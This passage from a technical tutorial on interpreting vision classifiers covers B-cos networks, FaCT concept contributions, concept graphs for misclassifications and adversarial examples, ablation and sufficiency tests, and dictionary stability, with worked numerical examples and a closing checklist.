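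where $a_l$ is the input to layer $l$ and $\tilde W_l$ is the matrix that layer $l$ acts like for this picture. The contribution of one input value is its weight in $W(x)$ times the value itself. In the example, the contributions are 2.1 and 1.6.

A black pixel would always contribute zero under this rule, because its red, green and blue values are all zero. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele therefore give the network six values per pixel: the three colour values and 1 minus each of them.

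An ordinary ReLU network nearly has this property too. As Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) explain in *B-cosification*, it computes $W(x)\,x + b(x)$ for each picture, where $b(x)$ collects the effects of all the constants. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained small B-cos networks that kept their constants, and in some of them the constants accounted for most of the gap between the two highest-scoring classes.

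Even without constants, the matrix of an ordinary network is hard to read. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which applies the design to graphs, therefore distinguishes the formal exactness of the sum from the meaning that aligned weights give it. To test whether the contributions are meaningful, Böhle, Singh and colleagues arranged nine pictures of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for each class fell on the right picture, which would be 11% by chance. A B-cos ResNet-50's own contributions scored 90%. Integrated gradients scored about 57% on the same network and 27% on an ordinary ResNet-50.

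Normalisation and attention fit the scheme if their divisors and attention weights are treated as fixed for the given picture. *B-cos LM* (2025) uses the same approach for language models. With these values fixed, the contributions add up, but they leave out each token's effect on the attention weights, as in the transcoder graphs. Vision transformers also add a learned vector to each token to mark its position. Part of the output comes from these vectors, so the pixel contributions do not add up to the whole output.

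Networks can also learn a substitute for the missing constants. Böhle, Singh and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 used the edges of the picture to raise the scores of all classes, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong ones. The contribution maps were correct, but they highlighted the edges of every picture. The problem disappeared once the training targets no longer required strongly negative scores for the wrong classes.

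### A dictionary inside the network

B-cos contributions show which pixels matter, but not which concepts. In FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore insert a TopK SAE without bias terms after a chosen layer. The later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, without whatever the dictionary missed. Reconstruction error thus changes the classifier itself and may reduce its accuracy, whereas in an ordinary analysis it leaves a gap in the explanation.

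If $u_{pk}$ is the activation of concept $k$ at position $p$, the score of class $c$ is

$$L_c = \sum_k \Big( \sum_p \tilde W_{c,pk}\; u_{pk} \Big),$$

where $\tilde W$ combines the SAE's decoder with the matrix for all the later layers. The part in brackets is the contribution of concept $k$. The encoder's ReLU and TopK steps multiply each value by 1 or 0, so the layers before the dictionary also reduce to one matrix per picture. Each concept's activation is therefore a sum over the pixel values $I_i$:

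$$\sum_p u_{pk} = \sum_i \tilde W_{k,i}\; I_i.$$

Replacing the class score with the activation of a concept in a later layer's dictionary shows how much earlier concepts contribute to that concept. In one picture of a school bus, an early "yellow" concept contributed 4.3% of the class score, and an early "curve" concept contributed 2.9% of the activation of a later "wheel" concept.

Concept contributions also add up in concept bottleneck models, but only in the last layer, not in the part of the network that computes the concepts. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes the usual design, which predicts concepts and then applies a linear classifier to them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses this design with a sparse linear classifier.

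### Checking the sum

Suppose a picture has a single patch, for which the dictionary gives "wheel" an activation of 2 and "yellow" an activation of 1. Their writing directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the reconstruction is (2, 1), with length 2.236. The class "school bus" is one B-cos neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) and $B = 2$.

The dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the cosine is 2 / 2.236 = 0.894. The class score is 2 × 0.894 = 1.789. Wheel contributes 0.894 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.073 and yellow contributes 0.894 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.716, which add up to 1.789.

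Now suppose the picture has two pixels, A and B, each with a value of 1. For this picture, the earlier layers and the encoder give A a weight of 1.5 and B a weight of 0.5 for wheel, which produces the wheel activation of 2. For yellow, the weights are 0 and 1, which produces the activation of 1. Pixel A supplies three quarters of the wheel activation, so it also gets three quarters of wheel's contribution to the class.

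| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Concept's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.805 | 0.268 | 1.073 |
| Yellow | 0 | 0.716 | 0.716 |
| Pixel's contribution | 0.805 | 0.984 | 1.789 |

Both the rows and the columns add up to the class score.

### FaCT's experiments

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained SAEs on pretrained B-cos versions of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer with a few convolutional layers at the front, keeping the networks' weights fixed. The SAEs had 8,192 or 16,384 latents. In the final versions, between 16 and 64 of these could be active per patch. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 3% in every case, and a ResNet-34 lost less than 1% on a dataset of 200 bird species. The SAE added less than 0.2 milliseconds per image.

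These accuracy losses are relative to a B-cos network, not an ordinary one. They also seem to be for one dictionary at a time. Tracing concepts between two layers requires two dictionaries in the same network, and the second would probably lower accuracy further.

To test faithfulness, the researchers used 400 ImageNet pictures and removed concepts one at a time, starting with the largest contribution. Class score and accuracy fell faster than when they ranked concepts by saliency (the gradient alone) or by Sobol indices, which measure how much the score varies when concepts are randomly weakened. The difference was largest in early layers.

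However, the competing methods were fairly weak. Sobol indices need many runs of the network, and with thousands of concepts the researchers could use only an eighth of the usual number of samples, which still took more than 32,000 runs per picture. They did not report a comparison with integrated gradients, which did best when Kim and colleagues tested parent concepts in an ordinary ResNet-50.

A few concepts caused much of the sharp fall in early layers, because they were active on every picture and removing them ruined the predictions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average activation vector, which an SAE without constants cannot store anywhere else. When the researchers protected these concepts from removal, the sharp fall disappeared, but the exact contributions still gave the best ranking of the remaining concepts. Some of the class score can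 therefore come from concepts that carry no information about the particular picture.

Volunteers in the user study found latents easier to interpret than channels. The study used 200 latents and 60 channels from DenseNet-121, half from an early layer and half from a late one. Attribution maps helped most with simple patterns, such as upward-facing curves, whose rating rose by 2.5 points out of five. Every volunteer's ranking of late-layer concepts correlated positively with the C² score, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of the 38 volunteers. Some latents still received low ratings. The volunteers judged only whether a concept had a recognisable meaning, so the study is not evidence about the contributions.

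### What an exact sum leaves open

Removing a concept changes the score by a different amount than the concept's exact contribution, because the matrix changes with the input. In the school bus example, removing yellow leaves the reconstruction (2, 0). Its cosine with the class weights falls from 0.894 to 0.6, and the score falls to 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72.

| Concept removed | Its contribution | Actual loss |
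|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Yellow | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| Both | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Removing the two concepts separately lowers the score by amounts that add up to 2.22, more than the whole score, because each concept also improves the alignment that the other benefits from. The decomposition treats that alignment as fixed. It is one way to divide the score among concepts, and integrated gradients would also give shares that add up. Measuring how the concepts affect the score therefore still requires removing them separately and together, even when their contributions add up exactly.

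The sum would also be exact with a worse dictionary. If a single latent had the direction (0.894, 0.447) and an activation of 2.236, it would produce the same reconstruction, (2, 1), and account for the entire score of 1.789. We could not tell from the sum that this latent mixed wheels with yellow. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that faithful contributions do not guarantee interpretable concepts. A FaCT latent needs the same tests for a single meaning as any other latent, though exact maps make some of those tests more reliable.

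Contributions also depend on which dictionary the researcher trained. Stability scores measure how well the atoms of different dictionaries match. The scores were 0.70 to 0.76 for DenseNet-121 dictionaries of the same size but with different limits on active latents. Two dictionaries could therefore divide the same prediction into different contributions, even if each set adds up exactly to that prediction.

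### Networks already in use

FaCT's concept contributions explain its own predictions but not those of an ordinary ResNet-50 that a hospital or company already uses, even if the two models give the same answers. Arya and colleagues partly solve this by converting the existing network. They set $B$ to 2, remove the constants and fine-tune the weights.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy. In the "longer training" row, the results for the network trained from scratch come from Böhle, Singh and colleagues, and those for the converted network come from Arya and colleagues.

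| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted to B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, longer training | 80.9% | 79.5% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT-Ti, a very small transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

Conversion often reduces accuracy only slightly, and for small transformers it works much better than training from scratch. However, the strongest ordinary ResNet-50 lost 3.6 percentage points. The extra training may explain why some converted networks did better than the originals.

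Conversion still produces a different network. In a ResNet-18, it raised the score on the picture-grid test from 21% to 88%, so it considerably changed how the network used its input, or at least how its matrix represented that use. Arya and colleagues compared accuracy and localisation, neither of which shows whether the original and converted networks rely on the same concepts. One could test this by training a dictionary on each network, matching latents that respond to the same pictures, and checking whether removing a matched pair changes both networks' predictions in the same way.

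## Explaining one prediction and testing the explanation

Most classifiers in use are ordinary networks, so the weights in their concept graphs are estimates. An explanation of a prediction that relies on these weights is therefore a hypothesis, which a researcher can test by changing the network's activations. Published explanations of individual errors often omit this test.

### A cat classified as a dog

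A reader of an Interlayer Concept Graph starts at the class and follows the strongest edges back through the earlier layers. At each node, attribution maps show which part of the picture supplied the evidence, and the nearest examples from other pictures suggest a name for the concept.

Kim and colleagues did this for a picture labelled "tiger cat" that the network, apparently ResNet-50, classified as a boxer dog. Their graph covers the top three layers and has two main routes. One starts in the lower half of the picture, where "striped feline face", "striped feline legs" and "striped cat face" feed a "striped feline" concept, which feeds both "tiger cat" and "tiger" with different strengths. The other starts in the upper half and runs through boxer concepts to the class "boxer". Kim and colleagues conclude that the network failed to resolve the conflict between the two routes.

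The edge weights and evidence locations are measurements, as far as the attribution methods can be trusted. But people name the concepts by looking at example patches and infer the cause of the prediction by looking at the graph. Kim and colleagues call the evaluation qualitative and don't report removing the boxer concepts to see whether the prediction changes to "tiger cat". The diagnosis also depends on what the picture contains. If there is a real boxer above the cat, "boxer" is a reasonable answer and the fault lies in giving the picture only one label.

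An explanation of an error also has to compare two class scores. Suppose a "fur" concept adds 3 to both the boxer score and the tiger cat score, while a "flat muzzle" concept adds 1 to the boxer score only. Fur is the stronger node for both classes, but it doesn't explain why the boxer score is higher. Attributing the difference between the two scores gives fur 0 and flat muzzle 1.

### A dog turned into a sea slug

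The second case from Kim and colleagues is a picture of a border collie that an attacker altered with the Fast Gradient Sign Method. This method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would favour a chosen class, then changes every pixel by the same tiny amount in that direction. The network classified the altered picture as a sea slug.

In the graph, a "sea slug" concept near the output receives input from a strong "black-white stripe" concept, which normally comes from the dog's fur, and a weak "sea-slug wrinkle" concept. The wrinkle concept can be traced to "wrinkle-like shape", "white-black rounded ear" and "white fur". Kim and colleagues conclude that the attack repurposed the stripes and injected the wrinkles, although none of the early concepts was corrupted on its own.

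These claims are about what the attack changed, so testing them requires the graphs for both the original and the altered picture. The two graphs are easy to compare because they use the same dictionary. If the stripe concept has a strength of 5 in both pictures but its edge to "sea slug" grows from 0 to 2, the stripes do have a new role. If the wrinkle concept rises from 0 to 0.8, the attack injected it. A researcher could then set the wrinkle concept back to 0 in the altered picture and check whether "border collie" returns.

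A graph with a few strong nodes may also fail to show how such an attack works. The attack changes every pixel slightly, so it could also change thousands of concepts slightly. If 1,000 concepts each add 0.01 to the sea slug score, they add 10 in total, but none of them would be among the five strongest in its layer.

### Nearest concepts in two class graphs

Kowal and colleagues use the Visual Concept Connectome to explain ResNet-50's errors. They build one graph for the correct class and one for the predicted class. They then segment the misclassified picture with the same top-down method and match each segment to the nearest concept in either graph.

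The network classified one picture of a tricycle as a rickshaw. The wheels and handlebars were nearest to tricycle concepts, but most segments, including the background and the folding hood, were nearest to rickshaw concepts from layer 2 to layer 4. The network also classified a picture of a church as a vault. The door was nearest to a church concept, while the area around it, including a cement door frame, was nearest to vault concepts in the same layers. Kowal and colleagues note that concepts typical of the correct classes were missing, such as children for the tricycle and sky for the church.

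The paper's text says only that the rickshaw and vault concepts "may cause the error", but its captions say that the network focused heavily on the hood and the door frame. The distances don't show this, because a hood segment can be close to a rickshaw concept and hardly affect the rickshaw score. The edges don't show it either, because they summarise other pictures of each class rather than the misclassified one.

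The comparison is also nearly circular in the last layer, because a picture the network classifies as a rickshaw will tend to have late activations like those of other rickshaws. The match in layer 2 is more informative. A useful control would be a set of hooded tricycles the network classifies correctly. If their hoods are also nearest to rickshaw concepts in layer 2, the hood alone doesn't explain the error.

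### Removing the named concepts

The most direct test is to subtract the concepts named in the explanation from the activations and run the rest of the network. Suppose the boxer score is 2 ahead of the tiger cat score, and removing the boxer concepts puts it 3 behind. This supports the explanation only if removing other concepts changes the gap much less. Those other concepts should be about as active on the picture as the boxer concepts, as in Granular Concept Circuits.

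*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compares removing a latent with blurring the part of the picture where it is active. The classifier, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny, recognised 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the 7 by 7 grid of patch vectors from the classifier's last stage, then chose eight latents by hand. These responded mainly to parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, though none responded to only one part.

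For each latent, Sharma used the 50 patches that activated it most. The table gives averages over the eight latents. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

| Change | Fall in correct class score | Fall in margin | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the latent's patch | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.5% |
| Blur 3 by 3 patches around the latent's patch | 4.50 | 4.91 | 22.0% |
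| Blur 3 by 3 patches around a random patch | 1.07 | 1.11 | 4.5% |
| Set the latent to zero at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0% |
| Set the latent to zero everywhere | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Set a random latent to zero everywhere | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

Blurring the selected regions clearly lowered the evidence for the correct class, but removing the latents changed no prediction. Sharma concludes that the latents help find image regions that matter, but that the classifier spreads its evidence over many latents and positions.

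Blurring a landing gear removes all the information the network could use from that region, including the shape of the fuselage beside it, while setting a latent to zero removes only one direction from the activations. The effects can differ greatly, as they do for the latent for flap track fairings (pods under the wing). Blurring the nine patches around it lowered the correct class's score by 5.8 and changed 54% of predictions, the largest effect among the eight latents. Removing the latent everywhere lowered the score by only 0.012, the smallest effect. Across the eight latents, the rank correlation between the two effects on the class score is −0.07. Eight latents are too few to estimate a correlation well, but blurring is clearly a poor substitute for removing the latent.

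Blurring nine patches lowered the margin by 4.9 on average but left 78% of predictions unchanged, so most of these pictures probably had large margins to begin with. A fall of 0.11 could hardly change their predictions, and none changed. The size of the fall is therefore more informative than the number of changed predictions.

The SAE's settings may also have spread the evidence across many latents. Its loss averages the reconstruction error over 768 numbers and the L1 penalty over 8,192 latents, so the penalty corresponds to a $\lambda$ of only about 0.001 in the earlier example of L1 shrinkage. Sharma also mentions no limit on the length of the decoder atoms, and without one, training can reduce the penalty by making activations smaller and atoms longer. A sparser SAE might have latents with larger individual effects.

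Both controls are fairly weak. A random patch may show sky, so the blurring result could partly mean that aircraft matter more than sky. A random latent probably has little or no activation on the picture. Better controls would be other patches on the aircraft and other latents with similar activations.

Sharma suggests that future work remove groups of related latents. For the fairings, a researcher could remove the latents that are most active in the same region, one at a time and then together. If removing the group lowers the margin by about as much as the blurring does, the group accounts for the region's effect even though no single latent does.

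### Sets of concepts that are enough

We can also test whether a group of concepts is enough to produce the prediction. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) look for a set of neurons that guarantees the predicted class whatever values the other neurons take. The set is minimal if it loses this guarantee when any one neuron is left out.

Their method works on a layer that feeds directly into the class scores and whose activations lie between 0 and 1. For each rival class $k$, let $\Delta_q$ be the weight of neuron $q$ for the predicted class minus its weight for the rival, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the two constants. If $x_q$ is the activation of neuron $q$, the worst-case lead over the rival with the neurons in set $S$ held fixed is

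$$\Gamma_k(S) = \delta + \sum_{q \in S} x_q \Delta_q + \sum_{q \notin S} \min(0, \Delta_q).$$

In the last term, every free neuron takes the value most favourable to the rival. The set is sufficient if $\Gamma_k(S)$ is positive for every rival.

Suppose a classifier chooses between "cat" and "dog" using the concepts whiskers, fur and collar, with weight differences of 3, 2 and −2 and no constant. In one picture, the concepts have activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1.

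| Concepts held fixed | Worst-case lead of "cat" | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 2.7 − 2 = 0.7 | Yes |
| Fur | 1.6 − 2 = −0.4 | No |
| Collar | −0.2 | No |
| Fur and collar | 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 | Yes |

The two minimal sets, {whiskers} and {fur, collar}, have no concept in common. The collar is in the second set because its near-absence is evidence for a cat. Hoarau and colleagues start with all the neurons and drop them one by one, keeping any whose removal would break the guarantee, so the order decides which set remains. Dropping whiskers first leaves {fur, collar}, while dropping the collar and then fur leaves {whiskers}.

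Hoarau and colleagues tested the method on a small convolutional network that distinguishes cats, dogs and birds, with 512 neurons in the relevant layer. The minimal sets contained 354 neurons on average when neurons were dropped in the best order, and 434 when the order was arbitrary. Even 354 neurons are too many for a person to read as an explanation. The sets are large partly because the guarantee covers every combination of activations, including ones that no picture would produce. They also found that several neurons often represented the same concept.

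In ResNet-50, the activations before the class scores have no upper limit, so the guarantee isn't available in this form. Estimating limits from a sample of pictures would give only a statistical guarantee. Hoarau and colleagues also turn the sets into heat maps, but the guarantee applies to the neurons, not the highlighted pixels.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) builds explanations from named concepts instead of neurons. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all other concepts in a list are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. For the boxer error, a contrastive explanation would list concepts whose erasure makes the network stop choosing "boxer".

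The concept vectors come from CLIP's text encoder, and linear maps connect CLIP's activations with those of the classifier. Checking that two concepts out of 300 are enough to preserve the prediction would require $2^{298}$ tests, one for each combination of the other concepts. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one test by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the prediction away from the original class. They report evidence for this assumption, but it can fail when a concept counts against the class. If whiskers alone give "cat" a lead of 1.5 over "dog" and restoring the collar subtracts 1.8, the prediction changes to "dog".

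They applied the method to CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG19. For a picture of a ship, one of the sufficient sets contained only "harbour", which suggests that the background supported the prediction. But most pictures have many explanations, and the number depends on how the concepts are erased. Besides orthogonal projection, the erasure methods included LEACE, which prevents linear classifiers from detecting a concept, and SPLiCE, which rebuilds the activations from a few concepts. For cars that ResNet-18 classified correctly, one search found an average of 1,602 contrastive explanations per picture with orthogonal projection, 167 with LEACE and 56 with SPLiCE. For lakes that VGG19 misclassified as pasture, the search found over 10,000 abductive explanations per picture. The searches had time limits, so the true numbers may be higher.

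Presenting one of these sets as the reason for a prediction would be misleading. Canizales and colleagues instead count how many pictures with the same outcome share each explanation. For a single picture, a researcher can report how often each concept appears across the sets the search finds.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Even when harbour seems to be enough for the prediction, the prediction may depend on harbour together with information the concept list doesn't cover. The orthogonal projection changes only the part of the activation vector that the listed concepts can describe. If the vector has 512 numbers and the list has 300 concepts, at least 212 dimensions stay unchanged.

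SPLiCE discards that remainder. With VGG19, rebuilding the activations with SPLiCE often changed the prediction before any concept was erased, so Canizales and colleagues dropped SPLiCE for that network.

Even a small reconstruction error can change the predicted class. Suppose the final activation vector is (10, 1) and the dictionary reconstructs it as (10, 0), which accounts for 99% of its squared length. If the class weights are (0.5, 3) for "cat" and (0.6, 0) for "dog", the original vector gives "cat" a score of 8 and "dog" a score of 6. The reconstruction lowers the "cat" score to 5 and leaves the "dog" score at 6, so the prediction changes from "cat" to "dog".

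| Vector | Cat score | Dog score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (10, 1) | 8 | 6 | Cat |
| Reconstruction, (10, 0) | 5 | 6 | Dog |
| Remainder, (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | – |

The remainder has only 1% of the squared length, but it decides the prediction. In ResNet-50's last stage, where the class scores are linear in the activations, a researcher can calculate the remainder's share of a score difference exactly, as in this table. In earlier layers, the researcher can test the explanation by running the network on the reconstruction alone and comparing the scores with the originals.

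This test matters for both errors that Kim and colleagues explained, because their k-means dictionaries left much of ResNet-50's activations unexplained. The dictionaries describe the activations of ordinary pictures, so an attack's changes could easily fall into the unexplained part. If the network no longer chooses "sea slug" when it runs on the reconstruction, the graph doesn't explain the attack. The SAE for the aircraft classifier explained 99.8% of the variance, so the unexplained part is a less likely reason for its latents' small effects.

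Influence can also pass through the remainder in the middle of a path. Suppose removing a "wheel" concept in layer 2 lowers the lorry score by 2. To measure how much of this effect passes through the layer 3 concepts shown in the graph, we can remove the wheel concept again while holding those layer 3 concepts at their original strengths. If the score still falls by 0.8, that much of the effect passes through layer 3's remainder or through concepts that the graph doesn't show. The concepts shown in the graph then account for about 60% of the effect. This is an estimate, because the split depends on the order of the steps if the routes interact.

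Subtracting only a concept's own contribution removes the concept and leaves the remainder in place. Sharma instead measures each drop relative to a run on the full reconstruction, so any drop caused by poor reconstruction isn't counted as the latent's effect.

### A second dictionary and other cut-offs

An explanation should also hold when a different dictionary is used. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed and paired each latent with the latent in the other SAE that had the most similar writing direction. Li then removed each latent of a pair separately and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the first change.

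The tests used two vision transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, each with five SAEs and 2,560 pairs. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the combination. No pair passed when the second SAE had random writing directions or when Li shuffled the pairs, so the matches are far better than chance. But in every combination, at least 30% of latents had no single equivalent in the other SAE.

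A similar writing direction is not enough, because the two latents may be active on different patches. Li calculates the relative error between what two latents add to a layer as

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of their writing directions, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of their activations across patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With $r = 1$, $c = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.95$, the error is 0.12. If $\rho$ is only 0.8, the error is 0.42, above the limit of 0.25, although the directions still match almost perfectly. This quick calculation predicted the result of the full test with at most 1.3% errors. A rule that compares only reading and writing directions made up to 3.4% errors. Li added the calculation after seeing the main results, but it also did better on a second sample of latents.

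The pass rates may be lower than well-trained dictionaries would achieve. Li trained the SAEs on 4,000 photographs. For DINOv2, this gives the larger dictionaries about 170 tokens per latent, compared with 11,000 for the DINOv2 dictionary described earlier. In one combination, 552 latents were active per token.

Two latents can also pass the test and still affect a particular class differently. Suppose removing one latent changes the output by (10, 1) and removing its match changes it by (10, −1). The pair passes easily, but for a class with weights (0, 1), the first removal raises the score by 1 and the second lowers it by 1. To check an explanation of one prediction, a researcher should therefore compare the changes in the score difference between the two classes. If a latent has no good match, several latents in the second dictionary may share its role, so Li also builds replacements from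 up to eight latents.

The cut-offs used to draw a graph can change the explanation too. Suppose a graph displays five concepts per layer, and in the tricycle picture "wheel" is fifth with an importance of 0.101 while "hood" is sixth with 0.099. A slightly different crop could swap their ranks, and the graph would then show "hood" instead of "wheel". Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the number of segments differently could change their graphs, and they give no rule for choosing layers. In the language model GPT-2, latents near the TopK limit were similarly unstable. Nobody has shown how often this happens in graphs for vision models, but it is easy to check by rebuilding the graph with different cut-offs and slightly altered copies of the picture.

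Counting complete paths in these repeats is important, as well as counting edges. If a path has four edges that each appear in 80% of the repeats, independently of one another, the whole path appears in only about 41%.

### A checklist for one prediction

1. Explain the difference between the predicted class's score and the score of its strongest rival.
2. Separate measured edges and locations from names and causes inferred by looking at pictures.
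3. Run the network on each layer's reconstruction, and report how much of the score difference is lost.
4. Remove the named concepts separately and together, leaving the remainder in place. Compare the effect with that of other concepts that are about as active.
5. Check whether the named concepts are enough to preserve the prediction, and look for other sets that are also enough.
6. Repeat the analysis on correctly classified pictures that contain the same suspected cue.
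7. Train a second dictionary with another seed, and compare the effects of removing matched concepts.
8. Rebuild the graph with other cut-offs and slightly altered pictures, and keep the paths that recur.
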